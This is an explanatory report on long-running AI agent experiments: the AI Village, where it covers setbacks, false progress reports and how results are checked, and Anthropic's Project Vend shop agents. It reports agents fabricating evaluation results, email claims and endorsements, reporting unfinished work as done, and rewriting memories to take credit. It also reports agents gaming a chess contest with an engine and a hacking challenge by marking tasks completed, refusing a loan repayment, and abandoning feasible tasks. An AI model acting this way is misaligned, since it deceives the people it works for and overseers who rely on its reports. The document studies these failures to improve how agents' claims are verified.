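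In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, the outside observer floomf2653 reconstructed the days in between from the Village's recordings. Claude Opus 4.6 had bet on the tennis player Sinner after hallucinating that he had won two major titles. Late on the morning of 6 August, it realized its mistake and considered selling the bets at a loss to repay the loan. Two hours later, someone broke into its account. The break-in drew the attention of GLM-5.2, whose goal was to promote the well-being of AIs.

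GLM-5.2 began to watch the messages about the loan and fit them into a pattern of manipulation it was already tracking. At 3.24 pm it warned the others of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". It meant the lender, an intermediary and another user, who all wanted the agent to repay the loan. At 3.57 pm Claude Opus 4.6 changed an instruction in its memory from ignoring all spam to ignoring all pressure from the "loan campaign". The next day it said it would not repay even if another user gave it the full amount.

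By then the story had also misled Claude Opus 4.5. It had passed on to a user a request to send all the mana to the lender, but when it found the message the next day, it could not remember writing it and suspected that someone had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 accepted this as another instance of the same pattern. The conversation looked wrong because Claude Opus 4.5 had told two other users that Claude Opus 4.6 refused to send the money, but had forgotten to tell this user.

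Manifold charges 10 mana to send a message, and dozens of users had paid this to tell Claude Opus 4.6 to honour its debt. One had sent 5,000 mana for the same purpose. The agents, who received this money, then misdescribed it in a draft article as a community effort to restore the stolen balance. The mistake has since spread to AI Digest's machine-written summary of the period, which attributes the account's rescue to "spontaneous community donations".

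floomf2653 believes that Claude Opus 4.6 would not have refused without GLM-5.2's warnings. The timing fits, and the edited line in its memory is unusually direct evidence that the warnings had an effect. But the agent gave another reason for refusing, namely that repayment would contradict its goal of maximizing mana. It could have thought of that by itself, and nobody has rerun the episode without GLM-5.2. The goal did not make the trouble inevitable, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also betting on Manifold, turned down a loan from a spectator, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. Claude Opus 4.6 later recovered the episode from the Village's history and described its broken promise plainly.

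Agents also made better checks during the same months. In October 2026 four agents ran a program that Claude Opus 5 had written to verify one of its mathematical results, and none found a problem. They had all repeated the same check, so any error in the code would have passed all four times. GPT-6 Astra read the code instead and found that a statement meant to hold in both directions held in only one. Claude Opus 5 remarked that two agents reading its code had found two defects that four agents running it had missed.

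## How agents respond to setbacks

To recover from a setback, an agent has to notice that something failed, find the cause, decide whether to try again or try something else, and record the lesson for its next session. If it gets the cause wrong, the later steps usually go wrong too. For example, an agent that has misclicked should click again more carefully, but one that has met a real fault in a website should probably leave the site. An agent that mistakes its own misclick for a fault may abandon a site that works and record a lesson that misleads it the following week.

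The best-documented case is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which joined the Village in April 2025 and was still running in November 2026. It often mistook its own errors for computer faults, and people or other agents had to correct it repeatedly. Its first long crisis came during a contest with three other agents, whose setbacks make a useful comparison.

### Four merchandise stores

On 26 June 2025 Binksmith told each of the four agents to open a merchandise store and make more profit than the others. They ran for 31 hours over 20 days. They sold through services that print a shirt only after someone orders it, so they needed no stock. Binksmith then checked the agents' accounts at Printful, the main printing service, and announced the results in a message that AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) reproduces.

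| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit | Orders the agent thought it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 | About 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 | 8 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 | Few or none |

The stores took in $979 in total and made a profit of $255, so Tekofsky's figure of about $200 in sales is probably roughly the profit. Claude Opus 4's estimate of 40 orders comes from AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a machine-written summary that also wrongly says o3 sold nothing and Gemini never listed a product.

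Agents quickly notice when a button does nothing, because the next screenshot looks the same, but they often miss failures that don't show on the screen. Three of the four agents did not know how many orders they had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent emails to an address at a domain that did not exist, and its Google advertising campaign never started. Most of the T-shirts came in only one size, which the agents learned after the contest from visitors, one of whom had bought an extra-small shirt that didn't fit because there was no other size. Agents can catch such errors in time, as they did with the wrong park address, but only if someone goes back to check.

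Claude Opus 4, the winner, was no better at finding the causes of its setbacks. It spent more than 75 minutes on a "Create store" button that would not work, searching the browser's developer console and trying other platforms. Then a visitor called paleink told it that the store's name was too long. It shortened the name and reported its first sale the same day. To attract customers, it published more than 25 articles on Telegraph, a site where anyone can publish without registering. Some of the articles were about a discount that did not exist. Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on Japanese themes and T-shirts at $14.99. It made $8.50 per order, compared with Claude Opus 4's $5.25, but had a third as many orders.

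### The plea for help

AI Digest's *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* is Gemini's account of its contest, with corrections from the organizers. On the second day, visitors falsely claimed that merchandise with Japanese bears was booming. Within nine minutes, Gemini had dropped its planned design, a neural network blooming like a flower, and started drawing a bear.

Gemini was much slower to revise its view that its computer was at fault. It blamed Firefox's password manager for blocking the sign-up form, then reported a dead "Publish" button, a paint program that opened whenever it tried to continue, and a home directory it could not enter. The organizers attribute most of these problems to misclicks and wrongly completed forms. They concede that the software behind its terminal did fail at one point, which must have made the other faults look more credible. In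 the week before the contest, according to AI Digest's timeline, Gemini had also spent three days debugging Firefox's source code until it fixed a problem with its interface. If the fix was real, the agent had a recent reason to suspect the software.

Gemini completed the last step of recovery but recorded the wrong lesson. It logged the supposed faults in its memory, and Tekofsky explains that this led it to expect the next misclick to be a bug too.

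On 9 July Gemini published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help" on Telegraph. In the message, which Carrigan quotes in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*, Gemini wrote that it was stuck because of "a fundamentally broken environment". By then Gemini's Printful store had been online for about a week, and Gemini had emailed the organizers' help desk and ignored their reply.

Two human helpers, Zak and Larissa, stepped in the next day. Zak found that Gemini was misusing the tool that returns a button's position on the screen, so it kept clicking the wrong things. The helpers also restarted its computer. Gemini uploaded its bear T-shirt with five days to spare, although by its own account only one day remained when help came.

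The restart may have made the lesson less clear, because Gemini could attribute the recovery to the restart and continue to treat the bugs as real. It still listed them in its article, and it suggested giving its $22 to a project for more stable browsers. AI Digest recounts that on 17 July, a week after Zak's diagnosis, Gemini was again emailing the help desk about "critical" faults. This time Printful's "Continue" button would not respond. paleink found that Gemini had tried to price its shirts below what Printful charges to make them, which the site does not allow.

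### Corrections that did not last

From 29 September the organizers gave the agents a week to help each other with recurring problems. The agents reminded each other to check where a bug came from, and AI Digest reports that Gemini once worked for more than 175 minutes without posting. The improvement did not last. Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, describe how Gemini gave its problems names such as "The Seven Layers of Validation Hell". At one point it hallucinated a chat icon on its toolbar. When it clicked there, the calculator opened, and Gemini reported a "chat-to-calculator bug", although the failure came from its own mistake about the icon.

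After Binksmith's correction about the "Atlas of Friction" in December, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a memory entry headed "The Day 252 Operational Reset: The Great Misinterpretation". In it, the model correctly wrote that the named failures were flawed constructs that had come from its own errors.

On 19 December, the last day of a chess tournament, Gemini asked the help desk to fix "game-breaking bugs". The staff suggested that it work around them because there was no time for anything else. *Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities* (Pillay, 2026) reports that Gemini found this "deeply disappointing", quit the tournament, and made itself the historian of what it called a "slow-motion train wreck".

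The December entry may have failed because it contained a judgement about old bugs but no instructions for handling the next one. An instruction to check the coordinates of a click, or to repeat the step with a typed command before reporting a fault, would probably have been more useful.

Gemini 3 Pro, which arrived late in 2025, persisted "without expressing distress", Tekofsky wrote. She told Pillay that both it and Gemini 2.5 Pro felt the world was against them, but that the older model took this as a reason to give up and the newer one as a reason to work out what to do. During one task, Gemini 3 Pro came to believe that a tired human was operating its computer. This diagnosis was as wrong as its predecessor's, but it responded better, asking for someone to get that person a coffee and then carrying on.

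Gemini 3 Pro also checked Binksmith's correction about the bugs by asking a human volunteer to reproduce them. This was a good test, and the volunteer could not reproduce them. But Kozobarich and Horwitz found that the agent then rewrote the event in its memory, leaving Binksmith out and presenting itself as the one who had disproved the bugs. It kept the right conclusion about those bugs, but its later sessions had no record of the lesson it most needed, which was that someone had warned it about its tendency to see bugs everywhere.

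Kozobarich and Horwitz report that some Claude agents stopped attempting tasks they could have done, because the Geminis had wrongly convinced them that the environment was broken.

### The manifesto and the tests

By the summer of 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone from thinking its computer was faulty to believing that an intelligent adversary was acting through the system. It logged what it called "irrefutable proof" of this in its "Hostile Environment Manifesto", according to AI Village. In the week before the organizers intervened, the other agents played text adventures, while Gemini opened none of the games and recorded 58 hostile attacks. It was also trying to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant peer-to-peer network, to publish the manifesto there.

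Gemini kept believing in the blockade even when it searched the web for a program to control its firewall and got ordinary results. It decided that the adversary was filtering by keyword and that its query had been specific enough to get through. It would have counted a failed search as proof of the blockade too, so more effort could not have corrected the belief, just as it had not in the search for the contact list.

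On 22 June Tekofsky asked the other agents to help, and told them to stay true to what they thought was "logical and real". They could also take control of Gemini's computer. Fifteen agents joined, according to AI Digest's machine-written account. Gemini sought their help in getting past the blockade and proposed dismantling the firewall with an old program called Firestarter. GPT-5.2 refused to touch the firewall's rules. Claude Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections Gemini had found were on ports 21, 22 and 113, which a firewall would normally block.

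Several agents pressed for two simple tests. One used curl, a command that fetches data from a web address, and should have failed if someone was blocking the network. The other used apt-get, a standard Linux installer, to simulate an installation. This was much weaker evidence, because the simulation downloads nothing and can succeed without a connection. Both tests succeeded, and Gemini wrote that the results disproved its hypothesis and that it was retracting its "hostile adversary" framework.

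These tests had advantages over the earlier corrections. Gemini ran them itself, neither depended on clicking in the right place, and the curl test gave a result that was impossible under Gemini's theory. But we can't tell how much the tests achieved on their own, because the agents also tried other approaches at the same time. Claude Haiku 4.5 spoke to Gemini like a therapist, Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested a game to distract it, and Claude Opus 4.8 asked the others to stop crowding it.

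The sources differ on how long the recovery took. AI Village gives nine minutes, but the times in AI Digest's account put the tests about an hour after Tekofsky's request, so the shorter figure may cover only the decisive part of the conversation. The helpers then installed Hyphanet. Several of them typed into the same terminal at once until Claude Opus 4.7 told all but one to stop. Gemini then published the retraction on Hyphanet, the network it had wanted to use for its manifesto.

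### After the retraction

A week later, Gemini's memory still contained the correction, and Gemini had started to accept the Village's goals again. But AI Village found it no better at achieving them and wrote that "everything is now a bug". AI Digest wrote in a later profile that the retraction "didn't hold for long", but didn't say when or how Gemini relapsed. The two accounts may describe different beliefs, since Gemini kept blaming software even though its idea of an adversary seems to have faded, at least at first.

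From 6 July, Gemini's goal was to write a web serial. Its command line was broken, so it pasted its chapters into the chat, and Claude Opus 4.8 typeset them, gave them titles and caught the continuity errors. By mid-October there were more than 3,000 chapters. Gemini had found a workaround and kept using it for months, which it had rarely done before. It once warned of an "unauthorized" serial that turned out to be its own work, but withdrew the claim.

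In November Gemini joined a software project to map the world's AI agents. It reported that the site's search and filters were "completely broken", then acknowledged that its tests were flawed. Twice it reacted with alarm when all its code repositories seemed to have vanished, but it had misread the output of the command listing them. According to the profile, after 19 months Gemini still attributes problems to its tools before checking, and retracts the claim only when others show it the logs.

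### Disposition, memory or interface

One explanation is that the model is disposed to react this way. Other agents also misclicked and filed mistaken bug reports, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only one known to have published a plea for help and a manifesto about it. Gemini 3 Pro had a separate memory and still came to regard the Village as hostile, though it had been reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's messages. Gadget Review's *When Your AI Rage-Quits* lists users' reports of Gemini falling into loops of self-criticism and abandoning tasks mid-conversation. Gemini had no notes from the Village in those conversations, but its behavior in them resembles its despair in the Village more than its suspicion of its computer.

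The best evidence against a fixed disposition comes from a different setting, a Pokémon game. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to finish the game and kept its long-term goals through "real and hallucinated setbacks". Google was describing its own product, and the agent had special helpers for mazes and puzzles. Even so, the same model could evidently make a mistake about its situation and keep going.

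Memory could explain part of the difference. In the interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky says Village agents can develop a persona through what they choose to keep in their notes. Gemini's notes included an instruction for each new session to expect faults. When the notes changed in June 2026, Gemini went back to its assigned goals. But it also kept blaming bugs while its memory contained a full correction, so the notes cannot be the whole explanation.

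A third possible cause is the interface. Zak traced the 2025 crisis to misclicks, and Tekofsky thinks agents that struggle with a graphical screen would probably do better on text-only tasks. That would also fit the Pokémon result and the thousands of chapters that Gemini produced by pasting text. But by November 2026, Gemini was working entirely through typed commands and still misread their output. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, which the Village's team wrote in 2026, says that Gemini has trouble with tasks "no matter how easy or hard".

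Most likely, the interface caused many of the failures, the model's disposition shaped how it explained them, and its memory carried the explanation into the next session. The Village cannot confirm this because it runs one copy of each model with one memory, so after the first misclick all three influences acted together. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would develop the same pattern. The organizers could test this by running one on the same kind of computer with an empty memory. They could also give Gemini's notes to a different model, or run Gemini from the start with its old notes and typed commands only. Each test would change only one of the three factors.

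The agent's visible thoughts are not conclusive evidence either. Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that Gemini sometimes treated a problem as a misclick in its thoughts but reported it as a bug in the chat. It may have known the real cause and reported a different one. But they suspect that a smaller model rewrites the thoughts before anyone sees them. If so, the relaxed tone, and perhaps the admission of a misclick, came from that model.

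### "I will wait"

Gemini was rarely idle. When blocked, it posted nearly identical messages saying that it would wait, and it did this hundreds of times, according to AI Digest. It recognized the problem in one message, writing, "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait."

The agent was persistent only in the sense that it kept returning to the task. Its hundredth status message had no better chance of helping than its second, because no message could change anything the previous one hadn't. Waiting can be sensible if the agent knows whom it is waiting for, how long it will wait, and what it will do if nobody answers. Without such a plan, another status message only fills time until someone else removes the obstacle.

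An agent can also fail hundreds of times and still make progress. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Raileanu, 2026), four agents started in a new Minecraft world with the single goal of killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. They did it in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after dying 605 times, or about once every three minutes. Without outside help, they wrote and debugged 2,783 programs, shared what they learned and recovered items their teammates had dropped.

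These agents ran on a much newer model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their failures were easier to notice. They acted through code instead of clicking buttons, and a player's death is hard to overlook. They still had to work out what to do differently after a failure, and they did so often enough to win.

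## False reports of progress and how results are checked

Most Village goals have no test as clear as the one in Minecraft, where the team could not be wrong for long about whether the Ender Dragon was dead. The first sign that an agent has run a benchmark or gained a charity's support is usually its own message in the chat. If observers measure progress by those messages, they can't distinguish an agent that succeeded from one that only reported success. A false report can also stop work on a task, because an agent that believes the task is finished has no reason to try another method, and its later sessions start from notes that list the task as done.

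### Work reported but not done

In July 2025, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests, with little to support the claim. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that the agent kept producing descriptions of documents, or application interfaces with nothing behind them. In one case it made a superficial attempt at a test, gave up, and then reported success and listed features that did not exist. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working on the same goal, claimed to have programmed a controller for wheeled robots, but it had run no tests and had no robot. In the games contest a month later, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong, although it never matched a pair of tiles.

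Some agents judged their progress accurately or too harshly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognized in the games contest that it was making no progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro was doing extremely well at an idle game, a type that needs little input from the player, but gave up because the screen would not scroll, when in fact there was nothing more to see. Anyone who relied on its messages would have underestimated how well it was doing.

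o3's false reports often concerned its own position. While the agents were organizing their event in 2025, visitors persuaded them to hold a public vote on whether o3 should stay in charge. o3 announced a result in its own favour without looking at the votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3. Tekofsky suspects that many of o3's falsehoods began as placeholders. When it got stuck setting up a Twitter account, for example, it made up a name and password to use for the time being, and after a few rewrites of its memory it could easily forget that they were invented. Tekofsky compared the agents and found that o3 did this far more than the others, but gives no figures.

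The practice continued after o3 was removed. In 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro presented a study that needed a language model to evaluate 160 items. According to AI Digest, it had no way to call one, so it wrote a script that generated results from its own expectations, and admitted this when GPT-5.5 caught it. In its memory on 5 November, Gemini described the goal of maximizing its followers as "successfully achieved, secured, and held against structural decay", though it had only 63. It had used its five most recent computer sessions to stand by. Two days earlier, the organizers had told it to stop contacting people, which left it less to do, but it could still post on the site where it was supposed to be gaining followers.

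Agents in other studies also stop before checking their work. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent with no tool for deleting emails tried to protect a secret by disabling its whole email program, and did not properly verify that the sensitive information was gone.

### Emails to charities and journalists

Over two weeks in autumn 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. The emails advertised the benefits website from the poverty goal and a daily puzzle game modelled on the *New York Times*'s Connections. Tekofsky found that most of the emails contained false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

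The story that Heifer International was using the benefits website began after Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each received a rejection from a different representative of the charity. Claude Opus 4.1 understood its rejection, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach" and concluded that someone there must have reviewed the tool. It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it.

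The agents then embellished the story separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the site loaded, when o3 had run the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool and that one or two other charities were about to do the same. Claude Opus 4.1 had both the rejection and Claude Sonnet 4.5's "social proof" in its memory, and over dozens of emails it began describing the tool as validated by Heifer and "deploying globally". Tekofsky found no sign in its reasoning that it had noticed the contradiction, and calls this doublethink.

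A false note in the agents' memories cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents also made false claims in their emails about the puzzle game, where there was no such note. Most of the Claude agents were accurate at first and began making false claims after five to ten emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organizations had deployed the game. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it to start the day, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied testimonials from such teachers, along with made-up user numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was inaccurate from the start, telling the maker of a games channel that it had followed the channel "for years".

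An agent that gets no replies has to change something, and the claims in its emails are the easiest thing to change. On that reading, the agents kept their goal and changed their approach, as strategic persistence requires, but did so by making false claims. The other companies' agents sent too few emails to show whether this is peculiar to Claude models. GPT-5 sent seven, some with invented endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all of them truthful, although its statements about its own computer were the least reliable of any agent's.

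While the puzzle goal was still running, the machine-written summary on AI Digest's timeline described "a massive 120+ email marketing campaign with some early engagement signals". This was its only example of the agents trying to make the game popular, and it did not mention that most of the recipients did not exist. The organizers later restricted unsolicited messages and introduced the approval tool.

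### The search for intended deceit

When Tekofsky published the examples above on 21 November 2025, the Village had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each. The organizers had not noticed a "smoking gun", Tekofsky's term for an agent stating in its reasoning that it intends to lie and then lying. They had seen many falsehoods that served the agent's purpose, but Tekofsky declined to call them lies because the agents' intentions were unknown.

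The organizers then searched more systematically, reviewing 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of intentional deception. They found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate information and then did so. The fabrications included web addresses that did not exist and actions the agents had never taken. This does not contradict the organizers' earlier statement, which was only that they had not noticed a case.

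The 64 cases in 109,000 summaries are about 0.06 per cent, or one in every 1,700. Tekofsky describes the review in two sentences and does not say whether people or a model read the summaries, how the reviewers decided what counted, or how the cases were spread across the agents. This makes the figure hard to use even as a measure of intended deceit.

This rate is a share of reasoning steps, so it should not be read as the share of the agents' claims that are false. Most reasoning is about where to click and leads to no claim. If an agent reasons 50 times while building a web page and then lies that the page works, the rate is 2 per cent, even though the only announcement it made was false.

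False claims could be more common than the figure indicates, because the reviewers looked only for stated intent. Before Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented its user numbers, its reasoning contained only a plan to include "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". The plan doesn't mention making them up, so the reviewers' search would probably miss it. It would also miss an agent that believes a nonexistent contact list is real, since that agent has no intent to deceive. The reviewers also read summaries of the reasoning, which may omit a revealing line, and even the full reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) compares written reasoning to something a tutor might say to a student, which makes it plausible but not necessarily accurate.

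The true figure could also be lower than 0.06 per cent. Some of the 64 cases may be harmless, such as an agent filling a test form with sample data and telling everyone so, and the count may include a single fabrication more than once if it lasted for several sessions. The share of false claims must have been much higher in some kinds of work, since most of the 300 emails contained at least one. That conclusion comes from reading the emails, and the search of the agents' reasoning adds little to it.

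### Chess with an engine

A report can also be true but misleading about what the agent did. From 15 to 19 December 2025, the agents competed on the chess site Lichess. Tekofsky reports that the only wins by checkmate came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, instead of choosing their own moves. DeepSeek-V3.2 won the tournament this way.

AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*, the account written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, does not mention Stockfish. It calls DeepSeek's program "a real achievement in agent capabilities" for playing more than 24 hours without help. Writing such a program takes some skill and is a sensible way to win, but the wins don't show that DeepSeek could plan ahead in chess, because the program relied on Stockfish to play.

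It is less clear whether this was cheating. Lichess forbids computer assistance, which seemed to exclude the agents altogether until Binksmith told them they could take part as long as they played only each other. An agent might have taken this as permission to use an engine. Tekofsky lists the episode among cases of agents gaming a competition with outside tools.

The same account is also unclear about whether the agents recovered from a setback on their own. Claude Opus 4.5 failed for 28 sessions in a row to make a move by clicking on the board, then switched to typed commands through the site's programming interface and finished with 91 moves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 credited several agents with discovering the interface independently, but added two sentences later that agents who had been stuck for hours succeeded as soon as a human suggested it. Both statements may be true of different agents.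 If Claude Opus 4.5 was among those who needed the hint, its recovery is much weaker evidence that it can abandon a failing method on its own.

The checkmates and Gemini 3 Pro's empty inbox were real results. In a hacking challenge, however, agents produced a false result by simply setting the tasks to "completed", according to a comment on Redwood Research's blog, apparently from a member of the Village team.

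### Real events taken for hallucinations

Agents that learn to distrust their own reports can become too distrustful. On 17 November 2025, the organizers asked each agent to start a blog on Substack and find readers. Nine days later, a reader asked Claude Opus 4.5 in a comment whether a model trained to follow instructions was too gullible for long tasks. The agent replied the next morning and said so in the chat.

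Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the message and took the comment to be on its own blog. It searched its four posts, did not find the comment, and announced the day's "fourth false completion", the agents' term for a task that an agent wrongly believes it has done. Claude Opus 4.5 then checked whether its reply existed. Substack showed a "1" next to the comment icon, but clicking the icon opened an empty form for a new reply. Claude Opus 4.5 concluded that it had hallucinated its reply and answered the reader again. It saw both replies only when it opened the post's main page.

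Even then, it published an essay on gullibility that repeated the claim that it had hallucinated. Another reader pointed out that the first reply had been real, and the agent corrected itself in the chat at about noon. The confusion lasted little more than an hour, which is short by the Village's standards. Both agents had formed a false belief while trying to verify something, one because it looked in the wrong place and the other because it misread what it found. Claude Opus 4.5 made a similar mistake in August 2026, when it suspected that an impersonator had written one of its own messages, until floomf2653 traced the message in the recordings.

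Agents made a more elaborate version of this error while working on the blogging goal. Several had left their blogs to help o3 repair an automated process in its code repository, and they noticed that different agents saw different files in the repository and different numbers of comments on the same post. Gemini 3 Pro counted eight versions of the repository among eleven agents, and the group published essays about living in "divergent" realities.

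The agents may have seen different things for ordinary reasons. Each agent has its own computer with its own copy of the repository, which stays out of date until the agent downloads the latest changes, and comment counts change as people comment. The machine-written summary, AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025), nevertheless presents the different realities as a profound discovery. It also describes the repairs as taking nine days but dates them to Days 237 to 239, a span of three days, and attributes part of the trouble to o3 editing a duplicate file in the wrong folder.

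### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence that an agent achieved something is a record that someone else keeps and the agent cannot edit. Donation totals and Printful's list of orders qualify, but a task list that the agent can mark as completed does not. In the 2026 fundraiser, the campaign page took its total directly from two donation platforms, as Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) told readers, so nobody had to rely on the agents' arithmetic. The agents were trying to beat an incorrect figure of $232, which came from an agent's web page.

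Screenshots come next, because they show what was on the agent's screen without the agent's interpretation. AI Digest advises researchers to check the claims in an agent's narration against the screenshots. The checker has to look at the image itself because an agent can misread an accurate screen, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it decided that its reply did not exist.

Action logs are weaker evidence than screenshots. They list every click and command, but a click that misses the "Send" button looks much like one that hits it. Logs are still essential for finding out how an agent did something. For example, Lichess can confirm a checkmate, but the agent's own commands are needed to show that the moves came from Stockfish.

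The agents' messages rank lower still. They are good evidence of what an agent believed or wanted others to believe, but poor evidence of what happened. Machine-written summaries rank last because they are based on what the agents announced, without access to the computer sessions, and can add new mistakes. Most people will read the summaries, though, because the Village's published records contain about 800 of them, compared with 1.14 million turns of computer use.

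An agent's later recollection may be no more reliable than a summary. In *Exploring the Mechanisms Behind Opus 4.6’s Refusal to Pay Back Its Loan* (2026), an instance of Claude Opus 4.6 received summaries of the logs and wrote that it had deliberately refused to repay. It based this apparent confession only on the summaries, because it had no other memory of the decision.

On Christmas Day 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 announced that it had completed its third act of kindness by emailing Rob Pike to thank him. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructed the events from the data behind the Village's website.

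Pike posted a screenshot of the email in his inbox, which confirms from outside the agent's computer that it arrived. The subject line matches the one the agent reported. The agent gave the time as 10.43 am in California and the screenshot shows 5.43 am, which is the same minute if Pike's clock was set to Sydney time. Pike was furious about the email, so it failed as an act of kindness, and nothing on the agent's computer could have shown that.

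If Pike had said nothing, the next thing to check would be the agent's screen. The agent reported that Gmail showed a "Message sent" notice and that its Sent folder grew from 58 emails to 59. A screenshot can confirm both, but they prove only that the email left the agent's account. Emails to invented addresses also go into the Sent folder, so most of the 300 emails to charities and journalists would have passed the same check. Tekofsky originally wrote that the agents "sent" about 300 emails, in the version of the post that Willison quotes, but the post now reads "attempted to send."

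The action log would show that the agent entered an address and a subject, typed six paragraphs with a command-line tool, and clicked a button, but not whether the paragraphs had ended up in the body of the email. Before sending, the agent noted that it had not yet verified the text with a screenshot.

Claude Opus 4.5's chat messages turn out to be accurate. It posted four in six minutes, and the first three said that the email had not gone out and listed what was missing. This is far better than Claude Opus 4's reporting in July. But a careful tone is easy to imitate, and a reader who saw only the fourth message could not have distinguished it from a false report of completion. Neither could a model summarizing the day from the chat. It would have read that Claude Opus 4.5 had finished three acts of kindness by 10.43 and was looking for someone to receive the fourth.

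## Shops, cafes and personal agents run for weeks

Someone often has to piece together emails and screenshots to find out whether a Village agent achieved anything. A shop is easier to judge, because its balance at the end of the month can be compared with its balance at the start. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, has put agents in charge of several real businesses and a simulated one that it can run as often as it likes.

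### A fridge in an office

In the spring of 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic had an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, called Claudius, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under its prompt, it had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge and, without the agent's knowledge, played the wholesaler. Like the Village agents, Claudius relied on its own notes, such as those on its cash flow.

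The shop lost money. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Selling them at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told people to pay into an account that did not exist.

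The discounts are the clearest evidence about persistence, because Claudius recognized a mistake and chose a better policy but did not stick to it. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes, and it also offered 25 per cent off to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes. Within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to please, and also names memory as a substantial problem. Either could explain the relapse, since Claudius would have handed out the same codes whether it forgot its decision or remembered it and gave in.

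Claudius recovered from its strangest setback, although no one found the cause. On 31 March it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it sent several alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day, recorded a meeting with security that never took place, and concluded that someone had modified it as a joke. After that it went back to selling snacks. Claudius returned to work with a false explanation, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept blaming bugs even with a true correction in its memory. An accurate diagnosis is apparently not enough to get an agent back to its task, and not always necessary.

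### A manager for the shopkeeper

The second phase went much better, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and ran machines in New York and London as well as a second one in San Francisco. Two other agents were added. Clothius designed and ordered merchandise, and Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set targets and had to approve financial decisions.

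After Seymour Cash arrived as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount usually costs only part of it. Seymour Cash rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many, or almost nine in ten. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Seymour Cash.

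The manager was not much better with figures. One of its messages gave a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which is about $64 too small. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had spent the night congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence", until firmer prompts stopped this.

Both agents ran on the same model, so the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected. An employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Clothius was more useful than the manager, probably because it had a separate job. It even made money on some of the tungsten cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs had bought.

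Anthropic found that procedures helped more than pressure from above. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time, and its inventory always showed what each item had cost. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, but both were more realistic. The procedure worked whether or not Claudius remembered the lesson behind it, as did GPT-5.5's script for preventing duplicate messages in the Village.

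The second phase cannot show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the prompts and the staff within a few months. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic therefore let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try both the old and new setups. Futurism reports that the newsroom's shop agent and its chief executive started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Much of the improvement in Anthropic's offices may therefore have depended on customers pressing less for discounts.

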